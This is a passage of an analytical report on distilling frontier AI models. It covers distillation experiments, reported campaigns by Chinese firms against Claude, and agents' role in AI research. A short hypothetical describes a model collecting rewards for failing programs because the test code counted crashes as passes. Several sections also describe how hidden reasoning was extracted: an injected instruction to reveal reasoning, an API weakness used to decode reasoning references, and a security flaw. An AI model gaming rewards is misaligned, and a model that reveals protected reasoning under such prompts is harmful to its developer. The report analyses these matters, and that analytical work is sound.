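If the student was already a decent coding agent at 70%, summaries taught it almost nothing and hiding the full traces was a very effective defence. If it started at 20%, summaries still gave it most of what full traces would have. The lower starting scores seem more likely. Anthropic used base models in its August tests, and base models without further training are poor agents. (The 88.6% may also come from a somewhat different test set-up, which would shift all the shares in the table.)

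OpenAI published a similar comparison in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. The student models learned coding and defensive security work, first by fine-tuning and then with a small amount of reinforcement learning. According to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, students given exact traces still did better after both stages than those given high-level summaries.

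Javaheri and colleagues disagree that summaries protect much. They point out that other researchers, including Anthropic in its August report, test the student straight after fine-tuning, whereas a real follower would go on to reinforcement learning. They also gave the follower an extra step that takes little compute, in which a weak model reads the summary and the final answer and writes a full chain of reasoning that could connect them. This reconstruction need not match the teacher's actual reasoning, as long as a student can learn from it.

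The first experiment used an open teacher so that the real traces were available for comparison. The teacher was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the student was the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, and the model that expanded the summaries was no larger than the student. After fine-tuning, the student trained on reconstructed traces was behind the one trained on real traces. After reinforcement learning, the two performed about equally on the harder tests, and both were clearly ahead of a student that had skipped distillation. However, reconstructed traces sometimes made the student forget more of what it knew about easy problems.

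They then repeated the procedure with three commercial models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, they also obtained the hidden reasoning through a security flaw, which they reported to the companies. The students again performed about equally well after reinforcement learning, whichever version they had learned from.

OpenAI found that full traces kept an advantage after reinforcement learning, while Javaheri and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared. Differences between the tests could explain this. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was light, and O'Shei doesn't mention any attempt to expand the summaries first. OpenAI also tested long coding and security tasks, where a summary leaves out more, while Javaheri and colleagues tested only maths on a 3-billion-parameter student. Both leading developers have an interest in showing that the traces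 they hide are valuable, but the direction of their results is plausible anyway.

For maths, the evidence supports Javaheri and colleagues, and hiding the traces mainly forces the follower to do more reinforcement learning. For agents, the question is still open. OpenAI's test with expanded summaries and a full-length reinforcement learning run would settle it.

### When the teacher is too strong for the student

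Small students sometimes learn less from a very strong teacher than from a weaker one, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. If the effect were strong, a follower would gain little from querying the leader's best model, at least for its smaller products.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) re-examines experiments by Li and colleagues that had reported such a gap. Those experiments compared students of different teachers, but never compared a student with itself before distillation. Kajitsuka and colleagues added this comparison for Qwen students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on five maths tests. In most cases distillation had made the student worse, so the earlier experiments had mainly shown which teacher harmed the student less.

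The students were finished assistants, not base models, and were already good at maths. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not establish what caused the loss. The students may have forgotten some of what they knew, or the teacher's solutions may have been poorer than the examples Alibaba had trained them on. Students whose weights changed less during training also lost less ability, which suggests that part of the damage came from training too hard on the new data.

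The earlier experiments also kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This isolates the effect of each teacher's reasoning style but excludes the strong teacher's main advantage, solving problems the other can't.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then designed a fairer test. They chose 15 puzzle-like tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average, kept every correct solution from each teacher, and used only students smaller than their teachers. In one comparison, the teachers were Qwen models with 14 and 72 billion weights. Distillation reliably helped on 11 of the 15 tasks, and on 8 of those 11 the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher. In the other comparison, one teacher wrote short solutions and the other wrote long ones. Distillation reliably helped on 10 tasks, and a capacity gap appeared on only 2.

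On its face, eight out of 11 supports the capacity gap more than the paper's conclusion does. But each test had only about a hundred questions, and most results came from a single training run. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four of the tasks three times each, no capacity gap appeared consistently. Where one teacher was much better than the other at the task, its students were as good or better. Most of that advantage came from the teacher solving more problems, and less of it from better reasoning in each solution.

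Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the capacity gap in pretraining, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss on ordinary text, where lower is better. In simplified form it is

Lₛ = Lₜ + g × (A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ)ᵞ

Lₛ is the student's loss and Lₜ is the teacher's. N is the number of weights in the student, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have reached by ordinary training. A better teacher lowers Lₜ but raises g, because the student has more trouble imitating it. If Lₜ falls by 0.05 and the second term rises by 0.08, the student's loss is 0.03 higher than with the weaker teacher.

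The second term shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data, so the capacity gap mostly affects small students with little data. It should have little effect on a rival whose model is nearly as large as the leader's.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that when the teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that, ordinary pretraining does just as well. This condition holds for a follower, because the leader has already trained the teacher. But the students in these experiments learned from the teacher's full probabilities, so the result applies better to a leader shrinking its own models.

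### From small students to a rival near the frontier

Most of these students have between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, and most of the tests are maths problems with a single right answer. A serious rival trains models with hundreds of billions of weights or more, already has good post-training data, and wants a model that is useful for almost everything. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate how much such a rival would gain from distillation.

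Experiments with small students may understate the transfer, because a small model's size limits what it can learn. DeepSeek trained Qwen students of several sizes on R1's examples, and their scores on AIME 2024 rose with size: 28.9% for the student with 1.5 billion weights, 55.5% for 7 billion, 69.7% for 14 billion and 72.6% for 32 billion. The 3-billion Llama model that gained little on MATH would be a poor guide to what a large model could learn from the same traces.

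These experiments may overstate how much a rival would gain from distillation, because weak students can make easy gains that a rival made long ago, such as learning to answer in the right form or to write out any reasoning at all. In Kajitsuka and colleagues' maths experiments, the students were competent to begin with and mostly got worse. However, they followed a fixed recipe, while a company would try many mixtures of data and discard any that hurt performance.

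Narrow tests also make distillation look more effective than it is. The training problems usually resemble the test problems, and Gudibande and colleagues showed that copying a teacher on a narrow task works much better than copying it broadly. A score on SWE-bench Verified shows that a student has learned to fix faults in software, but not that it has picked up the teacher's knowledge of obscure subjects or its judgement about which faults matter.

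Anthropic's October test is the closest to a real rival's situation, because a student that scores 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified is a capable coding agent. No published test has put a near-frontier model through its developer's normal post-training twice, once with the leader's answers in the training data and once without. Some followers have presumably run something like this, but they have little reason to publish it.

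The best current guess is that a large rival can close more than half of a large gap in a skill that it targets and can check automatically, such as maths or coding. The experiments give little reason to expect nearly as much for broad knowledge or for skills that are hard to grade.

### Students that pass their teachers

The method doesn't limit the student to the teacher's level. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem half the time. If the follower collects eight attempts at each problem and keeps only the correct ones, it will have a correct solution to more than 99% of the problems. The student then trains on data that is more accurate than the teacher, and a capable student could become more reliable than the teacher at these problems.

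A student with a much better base model can also outperform a weak teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on answers from a model about as good as GPT-2, which was four years older. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far better than its teacher but worse than it could with correct answers. It evidently learned from the teacher's answers what the task was, then relied on knowledge it already had. This matters for followers with a strong base model but weak post-training.

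Surpassing a teacher that is stronger all round is harder. None of DeepSeek's distilled students matched R1 on any of the four tests in the table above, even though DeepSeek, R1's developer, trained them on its complete reasoning. The most plausible way to surpass such a teacher is to distil first and then continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions whether or not the teacher would have found them. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but expected that going beyond the best existing models would still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

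## Reported distillation campaigns and what followers gained

Experiments with small student models and maths problems are a limited guide to what a large company gains from a rival's model. The other evidence concerns campaigns that US developers say they have caught, and nearly all of it comes from those developers. It shows how many answers followers collected much more reliably than how the answers affected their models.

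### The early accusations

The first prominent case followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. Lambert recalls in Interconnects that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of manipulating OpenAI's API to obtain reasoning traces hidden from users. OpenAI gave no count of exchanges, so outsiders could not judge the scale of the alleged copying. DeepSeek's researchers denied the accusation in September 2025, in material accompanying the R1 paper in *Nature*, but acknowledged that the web pages in their pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

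In February 2026, OpenAI warned US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was trying to replicate the models of OpenAI and other leading US companies, according to Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI also told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The same month, Google's threat intelligence team described similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities.

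Anthropic followed on 23 February with its counts for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It said it had matched internet addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their platforms. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and the Moonshot accounts to people whose details matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also checked the timing of MiniMax's traffic against the company's public product plans.

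Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A prepared follower can therefore start collecting answers from a new model within a day of its release. Getting a better model of its own takes much longer, because the follower still has to filter the answers, train on them and test the result.

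### Anthropic's later counts

In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) gives the period as 22 April to 5 June. On 10 September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger figures. All the counts below are minimums.

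| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
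| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | | |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | | |

The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover such different periods. Over two weeks in July, DeepSeek's average daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's, but Anthropic does not say how active DeepSeek was during the rest of the summer.

The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count many exchanges twice. Of the 45 days in the June count, 36 also fall in the September period. If Alibaba sent requests at an even rate during those 45 days, about 23 million of the 28.8 million exchanges are in both counts, and the total from 22 April to the end of July is about 157 million. On the same assumption, Alibaba's traffic rose from 640,000 exchanges a day before 5 June to about 2.3 million a day afterwards. Either Alibaba greatly expanded the campaign after Anthropic's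 complaint to lawmakers, or Anthropic later found accounts it had missed in June.

Anthropic's February and September reports together cover about 206 million exchanges. Not all of these were training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already captured. Attribution is also harder than it looks from the table, because the companies shared resellers. Some accounts Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

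The counts also leave out answers obtained through resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so users there go through resellers known as transfer stations, which pass requests on and hide where they came from. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a market that serves students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, at prices as much as 70 to 90% below Anthropic's. Resellers can charge so little partly because they use up free trial credits and sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. SenseTime bought such records, according to Anthropic, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. That reseller offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

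### What the followers collected

Most of the campaigns in the September report targeted Claude's reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between tags before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek exploited a weakness in how the API handles hidden reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning so that later requests in the same conversation can use that reasoning. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new conversation and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. These followers therefore had at least some of the complete traces, which improve a student model more than summaries do when the student is only fine-tuned.

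Several followers also used real customers' requests as prompts, which can draw on abilities that a company writing its own prompts would miss because it doesn't know about them. Xiaomi saved its users' conversations with its own MiMo models and replayed them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran a free trial of one model largely to attract foreign programmers whose requests it could use, since most of Xiaomi's traffic to Claude began as the trial was ending.

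Moonshot and DeepSeek also sent some live customer requests to Claude and passed off its replies as their own models' work. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The customers included an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, whose requests exposed internal code and working passwords. This practice also makes the companies' models harder to compare, because a customer impressed by Moonshot's model, Kimi, may have been reading Claude's replies. Testers can avoid the problem by downloading an open-weight model and running it themselves.

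### The US agencies' advisory

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), two days before Anthropic's September report. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic's report covers all of these companies except StepFun, as well as Xiaomi and SenseTime.

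The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but they describe the scale only roughly, as billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, and do not compare it with the companies' other work on building models. They also write that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, without saying by how much.

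In their section on DeepSeek, the agencies list 12 US models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But release dates show that several of these models did not exist in that period.

| Release date | US model on the agencies' list | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | | V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | | R1 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
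| 24 March 2025 | | V3-0324 |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | |
| 28 May 2025 | | R1-0528 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | |
| 21 August 2025 | | V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | | V3.2 |

No Claude model on the list was available when DeepSeek released the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek could have trained the later R1-0528 on outputs from Claude 3.7, and V3.1 on outputs from Grok 4. But it had only two weeks to use GPT-5 for V3.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out too late for any V3 model before V3.2. So the list can be right only if "V3" includes everything up to V3.2 and the period it covers runs to about the end of 2025.

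For the original R1, this leaves GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one of the smaller GPT-4 models, none of which writes a long reasoning trace. OpenAI's o1 does, and it was on sale before R1 came out, but it is not on the list. The advisory therefore neither supports nor refutes OpenAI's original accusation about stolen reasoning traces.

Smaller slips suggest that the agencies did not check the lists very carefully. The lists include "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI has not used. Moonshot's list has separate entries for Nano Banana and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, which are the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use. These errors are a reason to give the agencies' broader conclusions less weight than their official status might suggest, but they don't show that the campaigns are invented. Anthropic describes many of the same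 campaigns in far more detail.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5 until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Within a week, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The September advisory repeated the claim that Moonshot had used "significant" Fable data to train K3.

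Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, answered Kratsios with a joke. According to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, Xia said that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. But Anthropic first opened Fable to the public on 9 June, and 1 July is roughly when it restored access after the export controls ended. Moonshot therefore had at most 37 days to use Fable before K3's release, less the time when Fable was unavailable.

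That is still far too short to pretrain and refine a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It is long enough to collect Fable's answers and add them to the last rounds of fine-tuning, given that MiniMax switched to another teacher model within a day. K3's base model therefore can't have come from Fable, though Fable's answers could have improved the finished model.

Anthropic's own report gives the accusation little support. It says Moonshot's campaign mostly targeted Opus, an older and weaker line of models than Fable. It mentions Fable in only one distillation case, Zhipu's, and says that Zhipu gave up on distilling Fable's hacking skills because of the model's safeguards and turned to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model. Anthropic calls its cases examples, so it may have left out a Moonshot campaign against Fable, and the agencies may have sources that Anthropic lacks. Still, the published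 evidence documents Moonshot's use of Opus much better than its use of Fable.

Moonshot's fuller reply came from Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang denied K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its improvement to new architecture. He named a training method said to achieve with 20 trillion tokens what would normally take 40 trillion, and two changes to how the model handles long texts and passes information between its layers. This does not rule out some distillation, because a company can develop all of these and still fine-tune on Claude's answers. But Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3's open release, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

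In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it clear that Moonshot distilled Claude, probably including Fable, but also that this falls far short of explaining K3's performance. K3 is far larger than its predecessor, and Mowshowitz thinks it performs in practice roughly as one would expect of a Kimi model that size. An unofficial early estimate of its score on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks also puts K3 exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. That fits poorly with a sudden gain from Fable, though the trend itself may include years of smaller gains from distillation.

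### Replies from China

The companies have said little in public. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) was published, the day after the June accusation became public. Most of the replies have come from China's government. In July, the Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the American claims lacked any evidence and applied a double standard. It also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them. Xia's joke makes the same point. This argument has some force against claims about a newly released teacher model, but much less against claims about Claude models that had been on sale for months.

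After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for an end to unfounded accusations and said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. Neither ministry addressed the fake accounts, the exchange counts or the rerouted customers. Calling the practice normal is also hard to reconcile with calling the accusations groundless.

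American critics partly share the complaint about evidence. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no proof for the claims about K3. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a US think tank that wants stronger action against distillation, notes that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts. Anthropic has a commercial interest, but its reports are specific about methods, dates and account numbers, and inventing them about a company whose shares trade in New York would be a considerable risk.

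### What the answers were worth

Anthropic can tell from its logs how many requests certain accounts made. It has to infer which companies were behind those accounts, though the inference appears strong. It is harder to tell from outside the companies whether they trained on the answers. The evidence of training is best where followers also used Claude to do the engineering. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation software and then start and monitor the training runs, so Anthropic could presumably read about the runs in its own records. The effect on the finished models is the least certain.

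Lambert judged the February campaigns by their size. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, and thought they were probably the work of a small team that much of the company didn't know about. He thought the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns were large enough to improve post-training meaningfully, but still would not call distillation a crucial factor in what these companies could do. He also cautioned that the companies might have used Claude or other American models in ways that Anthropic had not tracked.

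Lambert's judgement on DeepSeek is now out of date, because in two weeks of July DeepSeek made about 80 times as many exchanges as in the whole campaign Lambert assessed. On Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, those two weeks produced 120 to 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's three months produced 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. If a fifth of Alibaba's tokens were Claude's output, and Alibaba discarded half of that, it would have 150 to 380 billion tokens left to train on, about 8 to 19 times the entire fine-tuning set of Olmo 3.

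It would be surprising if that much data had no effect. But its size doesn't show that Alibaba depends on it, because the data was cheap. At the list price of Opus 4.6, Alibaba's three months of data would have cost between $14 million and $34 million if four-fifths of the tokens were input. With the discounts Uren describes, the bill could have been between $1.4 million and $10 million. For a company of Alibaba's size, that is worth paying even for a modest improvement. Mowshowitz also observes that Moonshot would distil Claude even if it helped only a little. The agencies infer the campaigns' importance from their scale, and the low price weakens that inference.

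Most of the 151 million counted exchanges could have helped train only models released after Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus were already available by 24 April, two days after the start of the earliest period for which Anthropic has published an Alibaba count. If Alibaba trained those two models on Claude's output, it used earlier exchanges for which Anthropic has not published a count.

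The companies that collected the most answers do not clearly have the best models. By February, MiniMax had made nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index. From May to July, Alibaba made more than six times as many as Moonshot, but Moonshot's K3 caused more alarm in Washington. These comparisons are crude, because the answers may not yet have been used to train a released model and the companies differ in many other ways. Still, a follower probably gets most of the benefit from a well-chosen fraction of such a large collection. Beyond that, the quality of its base model and its own reinforcement learning are likely to matter more than additional answers.

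The White House said in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 that models built by unauthorised distillation look comparable on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* with tests of hacking skill. The tests had ten scenarios, each based on a real security flaw that Lebovic's team had found and not made public, including one that allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a large American bank. A model succeeded if it found and exploited the flaw by itself. Zhipu's GLM 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it had allegedly learned from, and Qwen 3.6 Plus also often beat Opus 4.6.

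The flaws were private, so a model is unlikely to have simply trained for the test. But there were only ten scenarios, and Claude may refuse hacking requests that a less guarded model accepts. It is also uncertain whether GLM 5.1 was distilled from Claude, because Anthropic's count for Zhipu covers June and July, after GLM 5.1 came out. Lebovic does not claim that the Chinese models are better overall, and he found that the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM 5.1. His results refute the idea that a distilled model must be worse than its teacher at everything. They are compatible with the White House's claim about full performance, which would take a much broader set of tests to settle.

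Claude's answers most likely saved the followers a good deal of post-training work, particularly on coding and agents. There is much less reason to think that companies with strong base models of their own needed those answers to build something competitive. SCSP makes the related point that benchmark scores alone can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering and distillation on the overall gap between the two countries' models.

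### Western models with Chinese teachers

American developers have also trained models on the outputs of Chinese ones. The commerce ministry said in July that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, and in September that some had disclosed doing so, but it named none of them. Other cases are well documented. Nvidia made its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models, released in July 2025, by fine-tuning versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on solutions generated by DeepSeek's R1-0528. The American developers of Olmo 3 also used reasoning from Chinese open models, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

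These developers did not need fake accounts or tricks to extract hidden reasoning, because R1's weights are free to download, its reasoning traces are complete, and DeepSeek's licence explicitly allows others to distil it. The ministry's charge of a double standard therefore does not address the main American complaint, which is about deception and breach of terms. The charge is stronger against the agencies' suggestion that heavy use of another company's model is a sign of weak research, since Nvidia used R1 despite having plenty of engineers and chips.

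Chinese models are less useful as teachers to the companies with the strongest models, because they are usually behind on the abilities that matter most. Western followers, such as universities and developers of smaller open models, benefit most from distilling them. If Alibaba did train Qwen on Claude's reasoning, followers that now distil Qwen are indirectly distilling Claude.

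## Asking a public model for help with AI research

SenseTime and MiniMax both used Claude for engineering work as well as for distillation. The US agencies' September advisory says that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own development. Such work helps a follower even if the follower never trains a model on Claude's replies.

Research advice changes a follower's code, methods and decisions. Suppose a follower is using reinforcement learning to train a model to write programs, and the model keeps earning rewards for programs that don't work. An engineer shows the leader's model the code that runs the tests. The code counts a crashed test as a pass, and the leader's model rewrites the faulty line. The fix will improve the follower's next model and every later one trained with the same code, even if the engineer deletes the conversation.

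To get this help, the follower has to send its code, logs and plans to a competitor's servers. A Chinese follower that reaches Claude through a reseller also exposes this material to the reseller, which may sell it on. A follower may therefore prefer to run a weaker open-weight model on its own machines for its most sensitive work.

### From an idea to a finished experiment

OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) sorted the work its researchers gave to coding agents by type. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the work.

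Models have so far contributed least to choosing what to try. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises OpenAI's interviews with its researchers for a second report in November. The researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than the agents at coming up with ideas.

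A model's weak judgement is less of a problem for a follower than for a leader. The follower already knows from the leader's product that an ability is achievable, so it can ask the model to list published methods that might produce it and estimate what each would take. Academic scientists use ChatGPT in a similar way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in seven fields. The scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate when exploring a new direction, but when developing a specific question they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

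Once the follower has chosen a method, it needs training code. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the code has to split it across many, feed each the right data and combine the results at every step. Much of this is well documented, and an AI agent can test its code on a few chips before the follower risks a full run.

Agents are much less reliable with serving code, the software that runs a finished model and returns its answers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed at 75% of complex tasks of this type. Serving code has to be both correct and very fast on particular hardware, which may explain the low success rate. This weakness also affects training, because reinforcement learning uses the same kind of software to generate the model's attempts.

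Finding bugs seems to be one of the most useful things agents do. Some training bugs raise no error message. For example, a run might crash, restart from the last saved copy of the model and read the same documents again, so the model learns less than it should. An agent can read the restart code, identify the likely problem and write a short check that compares the documents before and after the crash.

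At OpenAI, several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. According to the company's September report, attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. The Rundown AI also cites a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Such help could be even more useful to a small follower, whose researchers may have no experienced colleague to ask.

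Agents can also speed up the code that runs on the chips. A chip runs many small programs called kernels, each carrying out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Understanding AI describes a METR test task that involves writing custom kernels for Nvidia chips to speed up software for testing trading strategies. The task takes human programmers about eight hours.

Agents are well suited to writing kernels because a computer can check whether a new version gives the same results in less time. An agent can therefore try dozens of versions overnight and keep the fastest. However, a faster kernel speeds up only its own part of a run. If a kernel takes 30% of the training time and an agent makes it twice as fast, the whole run still takes 85% as long. A Chinese follower that trains on Huawei's chips has more of this work to do, since less ready-made software exists for them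 than for Nvidia's.

The last stage is running the experiments and interpreting the results. A training run can last for weeks and fail at any hour, and an agent can watch the logs continuously and alert researchers before the run wastes more computing time. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of such monitoring tasks. Interpreting the results is harder. If a test score rises by one point after a change, the cause could be the change, chance or a mistake in the test. An agent can repeat the experiment several times and plot the scores, but someone still has to judge whether the gain will hold in a model a hundred times larger.

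### What the public model doesn't know

A model's advice can draw on its training data and on what the user shows it, and neither normally includes a leader's unpublished methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of how much a leader holds back. METR studied internal data, scores of unreleased models and interviews with staff. Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential material, then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

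Those developers can already use Claude. If it could work out the same things when asked, Anthropic would have little reason to hide them.

Some of the missing knowledge is probably about failures. A leader that has tried 50 plausible changes to its training knows which ones stopped working in larger models. Researchers publish such failures less often than successes, so a public model's training data will include few of them. A follower that asks the model about those 50 changes may get sensible arguments for every one. The leader's staff can give the same model records of the company's past experiments, so it gives better advice inside the company than outside.

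A public model could still pass on some of this indirectly. If a developer trained its model on its own engineers' working sessions, the model might pick up their habits and favour certain designs in its suggestions without stating a secret. A follower would have trouble telling these suggestions from ordinary good advice.

### How often agents succeed, and how much faster research gets

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) has the most detailed recent figures on what agents can do inside a leading developer. It estimates how often agents completed the research tasks staff gave them, grouping the tasks by how long a person would need. For the shorter tasks, it counts only those completed without human intervention.

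| Time a person would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A success rate below 50% can still save a lot of work, depending on how long it takes to check the results. Suppose an engineer hands over 100 tasks of three hours each and spends half an hour checking each result. At October's rate, the agent does 138 hours of useful work and costs 50 hours of checking, a net saving of 88 hours. At March's rate the saving is only 19 hours, so doubling the success rate more than quadruples the benefit. If each check takes an hour, delegation saves 38 hours at October's rate and loses 31 at March's. (This treats failed attempts as worthless, which is slightly too harsh.)

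Better models may not explain all of the improvement. OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, and its researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate. For its September report, the company used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out the uncertain cases. People also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report.

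Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method, which Anthropic published in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and other internal documents and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was.

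A Claude model made these ratings, so the exact percentage is uncertain. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss for that reason, unless the rating standards also changed.

Neither company's figure shows how much faster its models improve as a result. METR tried to measure that at Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Globaia reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October, and says that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. On a simple reading, Anthropic's models would be improving at about 1.2 times the historical rate without AI help. METR had no comparison group, so the 80% is a judgement and much less certain than the 1.9. But it comes from outsiders with unusual access, which makes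 it better evidence than either company's account of itself.

A speed-up of about two looks small next to the growth in what agents produce. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens with the company's tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. Some of that output is surely of little use. But even if all of it were good, research would not go 50 times faster, because agents speed up only part of the work:

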